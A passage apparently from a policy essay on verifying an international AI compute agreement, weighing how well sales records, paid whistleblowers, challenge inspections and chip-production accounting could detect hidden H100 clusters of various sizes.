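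If the company sold the servers for cash last year to a buyer who gave a false name, the records would lead only to the company. Scher and colleagues rate four domestic methods as strong for finding a cluster of 16 H100s: mandatory reporting, buying chips from their owners, undercover deals and black-market monitoring. The first two need a willing owner, and the other two catch people who are trading. An owner who bought second-hand before the agreement and never trades again could escape all four.

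Legal powers therefore explain most of the difference between the two estimates, but they don't make MIRI's two-year target reliable. That target seems realistic for businesses that bought new servers under their own names, but much less so for anyone who took care to avoid records. Scher and colleagues' ratings for foreign governments also look generous, because foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales data, while domestic officials would have all of it.

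### Paying people to report

Insiders can reveal a site that looks like any other building from outside. Whistleblower programmes and interviews have a strong record in other fields, and Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective. A hidden cluster needs people to buy, install, cool and repair it, and each additional person who knows about it makes it harder to keep secret. If each had a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 10 percent with five people and 64 percent with 50.

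A site with 100,000 H100s employs hundreds of people, while one person could run two servers. This is a reason to doubt Scher and colleagues' equal ratings for whistleblowers at every cluster size. Whistleblowers might still help detect a large training run hidden across small sites. MIRI expects such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, and so a great many people.

Rewards would make each person who knows about an undeclared cluster more likely to report it, which matters most where few people know. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects because of their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money helped bring about a $415 million settlement in 2016 and shared an $83 million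 reward.

A chip authority could pay informants the same share of the value of any undeclared chips it seized. At 2025 prices, an informant would get $75,000 to $225,000 for reporting the company's 24 H100s and $3 million to $9 million for reporting 1,000. Paying only after inspectors had found the chips would discourage false reports, though the authority would still have to investigate many of them. The payments would cost the authority little, because the value of the seized chips would cover them.

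MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum, but it doesn't pay them. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see rewards as paying their citizens to betray their countries. That objection applies to foreign rewards, so a government could still pay its own citizens for reports about private owners.

### When the government is hiding the site

All of these methods become weaker when the government itself is hiding the chips. It controls the police, the utilities and the sellers' records, and can refuse overflights by foreign aircraft. Wasil and colleagues identified a way to evade each of the five methods that other countries could use without that government's consent. The government could disguise a site's heat and power use, buy through other companies, or keep the staff small and closely watched. They add that rewards may not be enough if employees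 have no safe way to contact anyone, and suggest regular in-person interviews.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be hard to conceal. They use production figures to set an upper limit on the size of such a site. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and the site can't hold more than that. This limit is too high to reassure a rival government, because even 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's training cap in little more than a day.

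Under the draft, governments may not use deliberate concealment to defeat satellites and other remote monitoring. A government that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. During those hours, foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

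The voting rule is a more serious problem than the number. The American and Chinese vetoes on the council would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. That rule would be difficult to copy with a council of two, but the draft could let each country demand a few inspections a year that the other could not veto.

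The number of inspections would still be a political choice. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, American negotiators asked for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to the defence-policy site War on the Rocks, each government's number reflected how much uncertainty it would accept, and no technical expert could have determined the right one.

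Foreign governments can also compare the number of chips made, according to factory records, with the number inspectors have counted. This check depends on accurate records, and a government that hid a datacenter might also falsify the output of its own chip factories. This would be a greater concern with Huawei's chips than with Nvidia's, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips and neither Washington nor Beijing controls TSMC's records.

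### Relying on declarations and records

Outsiders have a good chance of finding a site with more than about 10,000 H100s unless it is well hidden. A government with access to sales records can probably find most commercial clusters of 100 to 10,000. Below 100, the government depends on owners declaring their chips and on records from before the rule existed. A licensing threshold of 16 would put many small owners in that last group.

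Chips sold privately before any agreement would be much harder to trace, which is a reason to start recording sales, including second-hand ones, before then.

Weak detection matters less for owners who have little to gain from hiding their chips. By the earlier estimate, monthly inspections of a back room like the company's would cost $7,500 a year. If the company had to pay for them itself and had a 10 percent chance each year of being caught hiding its chips, a fine of more than $75,000 would make declaring cheaper. Losing $750,000 worth of chips would be a penalty ten times that amount. The same penalties might not deter someone who wanted the chips for a forbidden training run.
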